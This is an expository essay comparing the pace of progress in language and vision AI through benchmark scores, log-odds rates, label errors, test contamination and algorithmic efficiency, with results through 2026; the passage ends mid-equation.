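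Recurrence makes training slow. The network cannot process word 50 until it has finished the first 49, so hardware built for parallel arithmetic sits idle. Any link between word 1 and word 50 also has to survive 49 updates of the hidden state. The transformer, published in June 2017, dropped recurrence and relied on attention alone. It computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

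Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the vectors for all the words, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the comparison scores from growing so large that the gradient almost vanishes. Information can pass between any two words in one step, and the hardware can process all the words at once. For n words and vectors of length m, an attention layer needs on the order of n²m operations, and a recurrent layer needs on the order of nm². With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as many operations.

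The larger transformer that Vaswani and colleagues trained scored 28.4 from English to German, against 26.4 for the best earlier ensemble. Their smaller one scored 27.3 with about a twenty-third of that ensemble's training compute. From English to French the smaller transformer lost to older systems, and only the larger one set a record. (The 25.9 from 2015 comes from a different year's test sentences, so subtracting it from 28.4 would not measure progress.)

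### Next-word prediction

ImageNet's labels took people's votes to produce. Text supplies its own, because the right answer to "what comes next?" is already on the page. A language model of the GPT kind trains to minimise

loss = −Σ ln p(wordₜ | all earlier words)

where the sum runs over every position t in the text. A transformer can block each position from looking at later ones, so a single pass over a 1,000-word passage yields about 1,000 predictions to learn from. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is some 230,000 times the number of labels in the ImageNet training set, and nobody had to write them.

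These predictions also cover far more than object names. Continuing "the capital of Peru is" requires knowing a fact, and continuing a worked sum requires arithmetic. One training objective therefore draws on many skills, and a user can describe a new task in words, without collecting labels or attaching a new output layer.

Early evidence that this works comes from GLUE, a set of nine English tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included tasks with little training data to favour models that had already learned something about language. One of these, RTE, has about 2,500 training examples. Accuracy on it rose from around 56% when GLUE came out, not much better than chance, to 86.3% by July 2019 (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019, *SuperGLUE*). With so few labels to learn from, most of that gain must have come from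 training on other text. The models also grew over those months and used more compute and data, which *SuperGLUE* credits too, so the gain can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

### The scores, from GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Two transformers from 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, set the pattern of training a model on text and then fine-tuning it for each task. GPT learned to predict the next word, while BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In May 2019, SuperGLUE replaced the GLUE benchmark with eight harder tasks, and its designers rejected candidate tasks that a BERT-based system already did well on. MMLU, from 2020, has four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

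| Date | Model | Benchmark | Score | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2018 | ELMo-based (recurrent) | GLUE | 66.5 | 87.1 |
| Jun 2018 | GPT | GLUE | 72.8 | 87.1 |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | GLUE | 80.2 | 87.1 |
| Jul 2019 | XLNet | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | SuperGLUE | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| By Mar 2021 | DeBERTa | SuperGLUE | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | MMLU | 43.9% | 89.8% (experts) |
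| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | MMLU | 86.4% | 89.8% (experts) |
| Jan 2025 | o1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2% | |

GPT-2, from February 2019, is missing from the table because OpenAI tested it mainly on other tasks, without fine-tuning. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that most researchers first dismissed GPT-3 as an enormous expense for moderate gains. That reaction is understandable given the SuperGLUE scores in the table, where GPT-3 was far behind the best fine-tuned systems and only slightly ahead of BERT. But GPT-3 had seen just a few examples of each task, in its prompt, while the others had trained on hundreds or thousands. Anyone following the leaderboard in 2020 would have missed this, much as followers of the fine-tuned ImageNet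 record missed the rise in zero-shot scores.

By early 2025 the best models exceeded 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder test, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists on subjects from category theory to the tendons of hummingbirds. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model scored 74.2% using tools such as web search.

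### One model for text and pictures

About 14% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam need an image, so its scores belong partly to the vision record. Vision and language research had merged by the time the exam appeared. A vision transformer represents an image as a sequence of vectors, so joining it to a language model requires few extra components. In the simplest arrangement, a learned layer converts the image vectors to the size the language model uses, and the model processes them in the same sequence as the text. After further training in next-word prediction, on captions and on documents that mix text with pictures, the model can answer questions about a photograph.

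Looking back over papers from before 2020, Gwern found several that had trained a single network on different kinds of data, an idea that succeeded only later. These early attempts lost out to small refinements of convolutional networks because they lacked data and compute. What worked in a given year can therefore be a poor guide to which ideas will work at a hundred times the scale.

### Mathematics in 2026

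Language models advanced a long way in mathematics, though no single test covers the whole period. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an OpenAI model from about 2021 scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes high-school mathematics as still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems written for top experts.

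In 2026 they moved on to problems that nobody had solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the sequence. OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, in May and the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September. It released hundreds of further results on October 6. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

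A count of solved problems should be read against the number attempted. The October release solved 372 problems, but OpenAI had posed about 4,000 to its agents, a success rate of roughly 9%, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the list of failures. But the agents used only about three hours' worth of ordinary model reasoning per solution, and thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that 90 of the problems came from one ranking's top 500. A release like this could still consist of problems that happened to suit the model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi relays the reply that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it as a milestone decades in advance. That seems right, and it makes this proof better evidence about pace than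 a large part of the October total.

Forecasters did not expect it. After Navier-Stokes was solved, experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would follow by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Part of the reason for the speed may be that a computer can check a proof, so models can practise on problems and learn from reliable verdicts. This is much harder when a person has to judge the answers. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

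### Log-odds gained per year

There are at least three ways to compare the pace of two fields: by the log-odds they gain each year, by how long models take to match people on a new benchmark, and by the growth in training compute.

Between December 2015 and May 2022, ImageNet's top-1 record went from 78.6% (ResNet-152) to 91.0% (CoCa), which is 1.30 to 2.31 in log-odds, or 0.16 a year. Humanity's Last Exam went from 8.0% to 74.2% in 22 months, which is −2.44 to 1.06, or 1.9 a year. The ratio is twelve. The same arithmetic on other benchmarks gives very different ratios:

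| Benchmark | Period | Scores | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best single network | Dec 2015 – May 2022 | 78.6% to 91.0% | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | Jan 2021 – May 2022 | 76.2% to 86.3% | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-A, zero-shot | Jan 2021 – May 2022 | 77.2% to 90.2% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | May 2020 – Mar 2023 | 43.9% to 86.4% | 0.74 |
| GLUE | Apr 2018 – Jul 2019 | 66.5 to 88.4 | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 – Nov 2026 | 8.0% to 74.2% | 1.9 |

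The vision rates differ almost fivefold among themselves, and the fastest matches MMLU. (The GLUE figure treats an average of several kinds of score as if it were an accuracy. The MMLU figure rises to 0.92 after a correction for the quarter of answers that a guesser gets right.)

Much of the twelvefold gap could come from how question difficulty is distributed. Suppose a model of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)), and its ability rises from −1 to 1. On a test where every question has difficulty 0, accuracy rises from 27% to 73%, a gain of 2 in log-odds. On a test where half the questions have difficulty −4 and half have difficulty 4, the model gets nearly all the easy ones right and nearly all the hard ones wrong both before and after the improvement, so accuracy rises only from 48% to 52%, a gain of 0.16. In this invented example, the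 same improvement in ability produces log-odds gains that differ twelvefold. ImageNet looks more like the second test, with many easy photographs and a remainder of ambiguous or mislabelled ones. Humanity's Last Exam lacks a comparable set of easy questions because the filter removed them.

The filter also lowered the starting score. Phan and colleagues call the low results "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small movements near zero, which log-odds magnify. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam, and starting from that figure instead of o1's would raise the rate from 1.9 to 2.5 a year. ImageNet-A shows roughly how selection affects scores in vision, since it also consists of items that an earlier model got wrong. CLIP and CoCa were both tested on ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet without fine-tuning, and the gap between the two models is about one and a half times as large on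 ImageNet-A.

Tools make a fairly small difference to scores. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them in Anthropic's tests. The difference is 0.33 in log-odds, about a tenth of the rise since o1. Refusals can shift a score by a similar amount. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in independent testing although it refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. If every refusal counted as a failure, it got 58% of the other questions right.

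Finally, the two rates come from periods that do not overlap. ImageNet's rate is based mostly on the eight-year record, while the exam's rate is based entirely on the test years. The ratio between them therefore reflects both the difference between the fields and any general acceleration since 2022.

### Years to human level

GLUE came out in April 2018, and models had passed its human score within 15 months, by July 2019. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* puts DeBERTa half a point above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, so, going by the report's date, models passed that baseline at most 22 months after the benchmark's release. On MMLU, GPT-4 was still below the estimate for experts two and a half years after release, and models passed it some time before early 2025. In vision, the ImageNet contest began in 2010, and ResNets beat its human figure in 2015. Measured by the time from a benchmark's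 start to models passing its human score, language looks about three times as fast as vision on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and about as fast on MMLU.

The measure depends heavily on when a test was published. SuperGLUE's designers aimed for tasks just beyond the systems of the time, while ImageNet's chose theirs before anyone had a method that worked. The measure also needs a sound human score, which few benchmarks have. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that on most SuperGLUE tasks the human score comes from 100 questions, while models answer the full test. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, those 100 were 3% of the set. People scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%, but with 100 questions the standard error of the human score is about three points. On another task, the workers behind the human score earned $3.60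 an hour.

Declerck and colleagues also point out that the systems that scored above the human baseline were specialists. ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, scored 58.0% on a task about causes and effects, where people scored 100% and the best fine-tuned system scored 99.4%. A 2021 date for "human level" therefore refers to a model trained for the test. Some tests have no human level to reach, because no one person knows enough to take the whole test. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has questions on both category theory and hummingbird tendons.

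### Growth in training compute

Training compute is easier to compare across the two fields than test scores, because an arithmetic operation is the same in both. From ResNet-152 to CoCa's image encoder, training compute grew about 5,000-fold in 77 months, doubling every 6.3 months. For language, a convenient endpoint is Google's PaLM, which came out a month before CoCa. It has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50 times the figure for CoCa's image encoder.

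The doubling time depends on where the series starts. It is 3.5 months from the larger transformer of June 2017 to PaLM, but that transformer was famous partly for how little compute it took to train. Google's recurrent translation system of September 2016 took six times as much, 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a single English-French model, and starting there gives 4.7 months. Either way, compute went through more doublings per year in language than in vision, by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8, which is far less than twelve. But compute is an input that reflects how much companies were willing to spend on each field, and they may have spent more on language because the spending was producing results.

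### Did language follow vision, or did vision slow down?

On one reading of the two records, vision is a leading indicator for language. Deep networks took over vision first, and models passed the human figure on ImageNet by December 2015, about three and a half years before they did so on GLUE and five years before SuperGLUE. Methods also moved from vision to language. The transformer's residual connections came from vision, where training on a large dataset and fine-tuning on a small one was common before BERT. If language runs three and a half to five years behind, a forecaster can use the vision record to predict its progress.

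If that reading is right, progress in language should have flattened sometime between mid-2024 and early 2026, since ImageNet's record flattened from January 2021. GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU did saturate, but the field as a whole kept improving, as results on Humanity's Last Exam and in mathematics in 2026 clearly show. The direction of borrowing had also reversed by 2021, when vision adopted two methods from language, the transformer and learning from captions. Attention was used in translation even before ResNets. The lag seems limited to a few years and a few tests, with little reason to expect it to last.

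The other reading is that progress in vision only seemed to slow, because its main benchmarks had no room left for improvement. Language researchers kept replacing saturated tests with harder ones, while people kept citing ImageNet for vision. Newer visual tests support this reading. On Chartography, which tests chart reading, Anthropic reports 44.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.4% for Fable 5.2. In log-odds, that gain is three times the same two models' gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of it was catching up, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 72.5%, but there would be no such gain if progress in vision had stopped.

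This second reading explains the flat ImageNet record better, but it does not explain, for example, why longer reasoning helped so much less with pictures than with text in the exam by Kelly and colleagues. A model can write out the steps of a proof and check them, but if it has misread the hands of a clock, writing more does not let it look at the picture again. Longer reasoning, which is behind much of the recent progress in language, has therefore helped less in vision.

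## Checking whether a benchmark still measures progress

A benchmark is saturated when its scores stop rising or stop separating the best models. The top ImageNet score has been nearly flat since 2021, which could mean that vision models stopped improving or that the test had no room left for higher scores. Before extending the trend, a forecaster can investigate this by checking the labels, the scoring procedure, and whether gains on the test also appear on new pictures. Researchers have done these checks for ImageNet and published much of the work before the end of 2023, in time for a projection from the eight-year record.

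### The labels

ImageNet's original workers voted on one proposed label at a time. This lets mistakes through, because a worker can accept "quill" without considering that "feather boa" fits better. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected alternative labels from a group of image classifiers and showed five raters up to eight labels at once. They kept the original label wherever the classifiers all agreed with it, so the raters judged only about half the validation images. Their scoring counts a prediction as correct if it matches any label the raters accepted.

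"Are we done with ImageNet?" compared each model's accuracy on the old and new labels. Each extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. So by June 2020, about half of each new gain on ImageNet disappeared when people judged the pictures again. The record flattened about six months later, so this check gave a useful early warning.

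In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the individual mistakes of a vision transformer with 89.5% top-1 accuracy. The model made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images that already had multiple labels from earlier research. A panel of five reviewed them and found that 298, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the label. In one, the model had answered "bagel" for a picture labelled "dough". But a person who knew the categories would find 41% of the remaining 378 obviously wrong, so models still had room to improve.

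In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published the most thorough relabelling, ReImageNet, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They trained seven annotators and grouped related categories so that nobody had to keep a thousand in mind. Before labelling a category, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a definition that fitted them, because the category names alone are unreliable. For example, "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

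The annotators first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked. They then drew a box around each object from the 1,000 categories that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from two vision models. When the paper came out, they were still making a second pass, rechecking the images against suggestions from multimodal models, which take in both text and images.

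ReImageNet's annotators found that about 12% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong and that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet category. These figures depend on the annotators' judgement. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with the labels from 2020 and found that the two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

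Correcting the labels helps some models much more than others. These are top-1 accuracies on the images that show at least one ImageNet category:

| Model | How it learned the categories | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | matching images to captions | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
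| DINOv3 | comparison with labelled ImageNet pictures | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | training on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | training on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

Adding GPT-5.4 to the end of the ImageNet record would show a drop in accuracy of almost 20 points. Label errors account for about five of those points in a comparison with EVA-02. The scoring procedure may account for more.

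### How a model scores 91% when 12% of the labels are wrong

CoCa matched the original label on 91.0% of the validation images, but an observer who always named something that was really in the picture could match it on at most 88%. If the observer also chose at random whenever several labels were valid, the expected score would be at most 73%, based on the ReImageNet counts.

ImageNet's training and validation labels came from the same web searches and the same kind of annotator vote, so the same mistakes and preferences recur in both, and a network that fits the training labels learns to reproduce them. Beyer and colleagues give the example of "desktop computer". Most pictures with this label also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet categories, so choosing at random among the valid labels would give about 30% accuracy. The Noisy Student model scored 71% because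 it had learned which of several correct names ImageNet tends to use.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has results that can be used to estimate how often networks repeat wrong labels. The team had relabelled 31,250 of the images by March 2026. EVA-02 matched the original label on 90.1% of these and was right under both sets of labels on 84.4%. On the other 5.8% (the difference before rounding), it gave an original label that the annotators had rejected. The annotators had replaced the original label with another category on 9.5% of the relabelled images, so EVA-02 repeated about 60% of those rejected labels.

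The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 38%. Many of the wrong labels probably come from confusing things that look alike, such as two kinds of snake that are almost identical, and a model can make the same mistakes without having learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels. The rest of EVA-02's 60% probably comes from training on the labels. Some of the rejected labels may also have been right, since the annotators made mistakes. When they rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they accepted its answer, alone or alongside their own, about half the time.

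ImageNet scores above roughly 88% depend on both how well a model recognises objects and how well it predicts the way ImageNet labels them. Noisy Student passed that level in November 2019. For a forecast, it seems best to end the series there, or at least to give later scores much less weight.

### The scoring procedure

A standard classifier outputs one of 1,000 categories, but a multimodal model writes text, so the tester has to decide what to show it and how to turn its answer into a category. Kisel and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. On a sample of 625 images, each from a different category, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the original label and three random alternatives, 90.7% when the alternatives were ones that EVA-02 often confuses with the label, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 category names.

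Although the model and pictures were the same each time, the highest and lowest of these scores differ by 4.5 in log-odds, more than four times the gain from ResNet-152 to CoCa. A trend line that switched between versions of the test would be almost useless for measuring progress.

A multimodal model's score also depends on how its answers are converted into category names. LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, gave an answer outside the list of categories for 27% of the relabelled images. It scored 43.4% when all such answers counted as wrong. Replacing each one with the category name closest in meaning, as measured by a text encoder, raised the score to 52.7%. Letting the model name the object freely and then converting every answer this way gave 62.0%. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether multimodal models could match systems like CLIP at classification, and Kisel and colleagues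 trace the disagreement to choices like these.

Even the grouping of the images can change the score. GPT-4o scored 75.8% when each request contained ten images from mixed categories and 86.0% when all ten came from one category, because it tended to give the whole group the same label. A forecaster should therefore use scores from a single procedure or, if the procedure has changed, rerun some older models under the new one to measure how much the change affects scores.

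### New pictures

Researchers have tested thousands of networks on the same 50,000 validation images and kept the designs that scored well, so some of the gains might apply only to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from around the same years, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions.

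Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points in most cases. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. But the models kept almost the same order, and a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than early ones did. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points and PNASNet, from 2017, by 10.7. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old images, the later models should have lost more. The slope of 1.11 exaggerates how well the gains carried over, because a point is easier to gain at 60% than at 80%. In log-odds, the improvement from AlexNet to PNASNet is 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new ones. By this measure, about nine-tenths of the progress carried over, although ImageNetV2 copies the original labelling process and may reward the same labelling habits.

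Recht and colleagues concluded that all the scores fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, even though they had tried to match the difficulty. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained why the matching failed. It used the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed the object, and with only about ten workers per picture, that share depends heavily on chance. When eight out of ten workers approve a picture, it is more likely to be a poor one approved by chance if it comes from a mixed pool of Flickr photographs than if it comes from ImageNet, where the original workers had already removed most of the poor ones.

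Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, and average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) was a more demanding test because it introduced distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on. ImageNet's photographs lack much of the variation found in use. Its chairs, for example, are mostly upright and in ordinary rooms. For ObjectNet, workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomised the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did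 on ImageNet's own pictures.

Part of that drop came from clutter. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the test for giving whole scenes with several objects to networks built to recognise one. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), showing the networks only the labelled object improved performance by 20 to 30%. Unusual angles and settings still caused a substantial drop.

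Later models have closed most of these gaps. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a network trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images. Zero-shot, it scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The line from 2019 would put its ImageNetV2 score at 74.6%. Broader training data is probably the main reason for the improvement, because web images show many more odd angles and untidy rooms than ImageNet does. A forecaster who assumed that the 2019 drop would stay the same would have been too pessimistic about later models.

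### Leaked test items

In language, a larger worry is contamination, where test items leak into the training data. Language models train on text from much of the web, where people post benchmark questions, often with the answers. A model can then get an item right by recalling an answer it could not have worked out. If a share f of the items has leaked and the model would otherwise get a share p of them right, memorizing every leaked answer adds f × (1 − p) to its score. With a tenth of the items leaked and a true accuracy of 60%, the score rises by four percentage points. Leakage can also create a false upward trend in scores, because each new model trains on more recent web pages, and people have had longer to post the questions there.

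Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 ImageNet validation images, 1.6% of the total, in the training set. The copies lowered scores on those images because ImageNet's builders had removed duplicates within each category but not between categories, so every copy had a different label in training than in validation. A ResNet-50 got 26.9% of the leaked images right, and 40.2% after retraining without the copies. Its overall accuracy was 76.0% both times, since a 13-point change on 1.6% of the images contributes only about 0.2 points. In language tests, leaked questions usually come with the right answer, so leakage should normally raise scores, and the effect could be much larger if most of a test has leaked.

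Exact copies are the easiest to find. Vasudevan and colleagues also saw many near-duplicates, such as another photograph from the same shoot. In text, a near-duplicate could be a reworded or translated question. Every ObjectNet picture has a red border one pixel wide to make copies easier to trace. A more general check is to write new questions of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did with pictures, and see whether scores fall more than the difference in difficulty can explain.

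### Hard items and wrong answers

ImageNet-A and Humanity's Last Exam both started from items that models of the time got wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when it disagrees with an incorrect official answer, so this kind of filter can collect items with incorrect answers.

In November 2026 Guo measured the effect by running such filters on ImageNet's validation images, using ReImageNet to identify wrong labels. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind that someone building a hard test would want.

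The arithmetic behind this is simple. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that pass the filter and f the share of all images that pass, then

share of wrong labels among the images that pass = π × c / f

Here the filter passes 3.8% of all images (f), and 61% of those have wrong labels. This implies that about 21% of mislabelled images pass (c), compared with only about 1.7% of correctly labelled ones. As models improve, they fail on fewer correctly labelled images but are still marked wrong on mislabelled ones, so a stricter filter leaves a higher share of label errors. Guo found that each halving of f multiplies the error rate among the images that pass by about 1.4.

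Careful review afterwards can undo much of this. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects, and in a sample that one annotator relabelled, 10% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of this type, is worse, with no correct answer listed for 32% of the images it took from ImageNet. Wrong answers distort models' scores more than their ranking. When Guo accepted only the objects that ReImageNet's annotators had found, none of the top ten models on those images moved more than two places.

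Humanity's Last Exam also had human reviewers, and Guo gives no error rate for it. But as models improve, any questions with wrong answers in its key will make up a growing share of the ones they miss, and progress will appear to slow before scores reach 100%.

### Telling a flat test from a flat field

If very different models all stop at about the same score, the test is probably limiting their scores. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* finds that recent zero-shot models score between 83% and 85% on the original validation labels. On a cleaner set, the same models all score between 91% and 93%, about eight points higher but still close together.

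Another sign that a benchmark no longer measures progress is that scores on related tests keep rising while its own do not. Between CoCa in 2022 and the Perception Encoder in 2025, zero-shot accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.4% on ImageNet but rose from 82.7% to 88.2% on ObjectNet and from 90.2% to 92.6% on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* also lists an older and much larger model, LiT-22B, at 87.6% on ObjectNet, so the best score there has been levelling off too. The more recent gain was in size, as the Perception Encoder's image encoder has less than a tenth as many parameters as LiT-22B's.

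The most direct check is to read the model's mistakes, and a small sample is enough. Vasudevan and colleagues drew 100 of their model's errors on ImageNetV2 and found that in 47 of them, the model's answer was correct or the label had a problem. They also built a test from 68 clear model mistakes. Most networks from AlexNet to the ResNets get 10 to 25 of these right, and CoCa gets 42. The strongest models were therefore still making fewer obvious errors while the main score hardly moved.

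A plateau in benchmark scores is stronger evidence that the field itself has stalled when the benchmark's answers are sound, people score well above the models, and newly made items give the same result. Reading analog clocks seems closer to this case, as the best model in early 2026 was still far behind people.

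## Dividing past gains among computing power, data and better methods

Error on ImageNet fell by more than half between the 152-layer ResNet of 2015 and CoCa in 2022. Over the same years, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, the number of training images rose from 1.28 million to nearly five billion, and researchers found better ways to train. A forecaster needs to know how much each cause contributed, because they are unlikely to keep growing at their past rates. Computing power requires money and electricity, the supply of images and text is finite, and new methods depend on further discoveries.

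Effective compute, the usual way to combine hardware and methods, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through better methods. If new methods halve the compute needed for a given score, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Suppose effective compute in some field has grown eightfold a year, and training compute then stops growing while methods improve as before. If methods had supplied a factor of two each year and compute a factor of four, effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold over the next ten years. If methods had instead supplied the factor of four, it would grow about a millionfold, although the past record would look the same in both cases.

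### Holding the score fixed

The most direct way to measure gains from better methods is to pick a score and see how much less compute later networks need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1%. They retrained well-known designs from public code and counted the operations each one used to reach that score. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Under Moore's law, the old trend of chip density doubling about every two years, hardware would have become only 11 times more efficient in that time.

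Some designs saved compute by learning from fewer passes through the training images, and others by doing less arithmetic in each pass:

| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's 0.38 means that each pass took more arithmetic than AlexNet's, but it needed so few passes that it still came out ahead.

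The total depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes and gained only 0.3 points in the rest. If training had stopped there, the measured reduction in compute would be 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how far the weights move at each step, which often made a network's measured efficiency two to four times higher. When they shrank a ResNet-50 to a size better suited to such a low target, it needed 2.1 times less compute without any new idea.

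They nevertheless think 44 is too low. The measurement starts only once a system has reached the score, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to match AlexNet might have taken an enormous amount of compute, though nobody knows how much.

Measuring progress against a fixed accuracy target also requires choosing the target. Hernandez and Brown also tried ResNet-50's accuracy, found a tenfold saving in compute and reported a halving time of 17 months, close to their first figure. (A tenfold saving over the four years they give is a halving every 14 months.) Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that the choice of target can change the rate about tenfold. They estimate that the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy halves every 7.7 months, for 84% every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months. New methods save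 little compute on an easy target because an old network can reach it with slightly more. If the target is so hard that an old network can't reach it with any practical amount of compute, the saving has almost no upper limit.

The objection is right in principle, but nearly all of the tenfold range comes from the 88% target. For targets between 60% and 84%, the rate varies by a factor of only 1.4. ImageNet scores above about 88% partly measure how well a network predicts the labellers' habits, which is a good reason to leave that target out.

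People still measure progress this way. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. The time halved roughly every five months, although some of the speedup came from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer operations. Each one-percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, and two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

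### Fitting one equation to many networks

Erdil and Besiroglu avoid choosing a target by fitting a single equation to 124 networks tested on ImageNet. For each one they used the year, the training compute, the number of training images and the top-1 accuracy P. With their estimates filled in, the equations are

log-odds(P) = log-odds(σ(C) × σ(D)) + noise

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

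D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

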